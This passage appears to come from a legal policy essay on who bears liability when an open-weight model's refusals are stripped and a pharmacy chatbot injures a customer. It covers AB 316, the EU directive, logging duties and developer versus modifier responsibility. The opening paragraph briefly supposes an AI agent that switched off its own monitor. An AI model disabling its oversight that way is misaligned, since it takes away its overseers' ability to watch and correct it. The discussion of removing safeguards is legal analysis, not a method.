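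California's AB 316 is more useful to an individual bringing a claim. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company whose agent switched off its own monitor, for example, couldn't use that argument.

The law doesn't make the defendant liable, and the claimant still has to prove her case. The defendant can dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person or company. Those arguments depend on records. For example, a pharmacy that wants to shift part of the blame to whoever modified its AI system has to show that the modified version was the one running.

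### One injury and four parties

Suppose that in 2027 a developer commercially releases an open-weight model in the EU. A modifier removes the model's refusals and sells the modified version. A pharmacy chain builds it into a chatbot under its own name, and a customer takes a double dose and is hurt.

Under the directive, the customer can probably claim from the chain as the chatbot's manufacturer. She can also claim from the modifier, who supplied a defective part and may count as the manufacturer of the modified model. Her claim against the developer is harder because the refusals worked when the model left its control. If several of them are liable, she can recover the full amount from any one of them, and they can divide it among themselves afterwards.

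The records would affect each party differently:

| Party | A reliable log | A flag | A missing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The release-day hash and test results help show that its model still refused such requests | A report that stripped copies were causing injuries shows that it knew of the danger | Without release-day tests, it is harder to prove that the defect came later |
| Modifier | The training record shows what they changed and when they supplied it | An "uncensored" label shows that the removal was deliberate | They may be impossible to find |
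| Pharmacy chain | The download record helps it recover money from the modifier, but shows that it chose this version | An unread warning helps to prove carelessness | Withholding a log leads to a presumed defect; never having had one may not |
| Customer | The conversation helps prove the defect and the cause | A public warning about the model helps make her claim plausible enough for disclosure | She may have to rely on her screenshot and the presumptions |

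The chain can't avoid product liability just by using its log to prove that it acted in good faith, because manufacturers are liable for defective products even when they were careful. Good faith matters more in a negligence claim, or when the chain and the modifier argue over who should bear the cost.

The customer doesn't need to find out who removed the refusals, because an identifiable company supplied the chatbot. The chain does need to find out if it wants its money back. If the person responsible is known only by a pseudonym on a model-sharing site, the chain will probably have to bear the loss itself.

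If the modifier had instead given the model away as a hobby, the directive would probably not apply to them, and even a perfect record of who removed the refusals would help only with a claim under national law.

### Whether logging duties deter removal

An administrator who knows that a court may read the log has a reason to ask before switching off a filter. The presumption of a defect makes hiding the log risky. Compulsory logging also removes the disadvantage a careful company faces when it creates evidence that its competitors avoid creating.

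The opposing argument is that these duties reach the people who were already easiest to find. Under the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), people who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have a deployer's duties. The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. Someone who wants a model without refusals can therefore run one at home without keeping a log. Inside companies, strict controls may push staff towards tools their employer can't see, as Otsuka and colleagues warn.

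There is little evidence on whether logging duties drive people away. 10a Labs recorded growth in models stripped of their safeguards, but that growth came before the EU's duties applied and followed the release of a program that made removal easy, so it isn't evidence of such an effect.

Logging duties will probably reduce careless removals more than deliberate ones. A log could influence the pharmacy's administrator, who has a job to lose and may not have thought about the filter at all, but not a modifier who works under a pseudonym and advertises that the refusals are gone.

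The law could also do more to reward good records. Currently, a company that voluntarily logs its filter changes creates evidence that claimants can use against it, which a less careful company wouldn't have. Courts or legislators could make a complete log count in a company's favour when fines or negligence are assessed.

### Whether a known removal should relieve the developer

The case for relieving the developer of liability is that it didn't make the change and couldn't stop it. Product law generally works this way, so if a garage removes a car's brakes, the injured person would sue the garage. Article 25 of the EU AI Act follows the same principle for high-risk systems by treating whoever modifies the system as its new provider. Developers who remained liable for every altered copy might stop releasing weights, and researchers and small companies would then lose access to them.

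The counterargument is that removing a model's refusals is easy and common, whereas removing a car's brakes takes effort and few garages do it. A developer that releases weights today knows that somebody will probably remove the refusals, perhaps within days. The guidelines indirectly support this view. The Commission makes those who make large changes to a model responsible for systemic risk, partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such changes. That reasoning doesn't excuse a developer from considering a small, easy change that it can readily foresee.

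The directive's definition of a substantial modification gives developers a reason to leave foreseeable changes out of their risk assessments. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee it in the initial risk assessment. A developer that writes "users will remove the refusals" may therefore find it harder to pass liability to the modifier, while one that leaves the sentence out has a better argument that the change was unforeseen. A law that depends on good records shouldn't reward that omission, though a court might not accept the argument.

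It seems right to relieve the developer of all liability when the modifier did something expensive or unusual, or concealed the change. When removal was cheap and predictable, a known modifier should share the liability, but the developer's share should not automatically end. That share could depend on what the developer did before release, such as testing how dangerous the model was without its refusals and how easily they could be removed. A dated record of those tests would then protect a careful developer.
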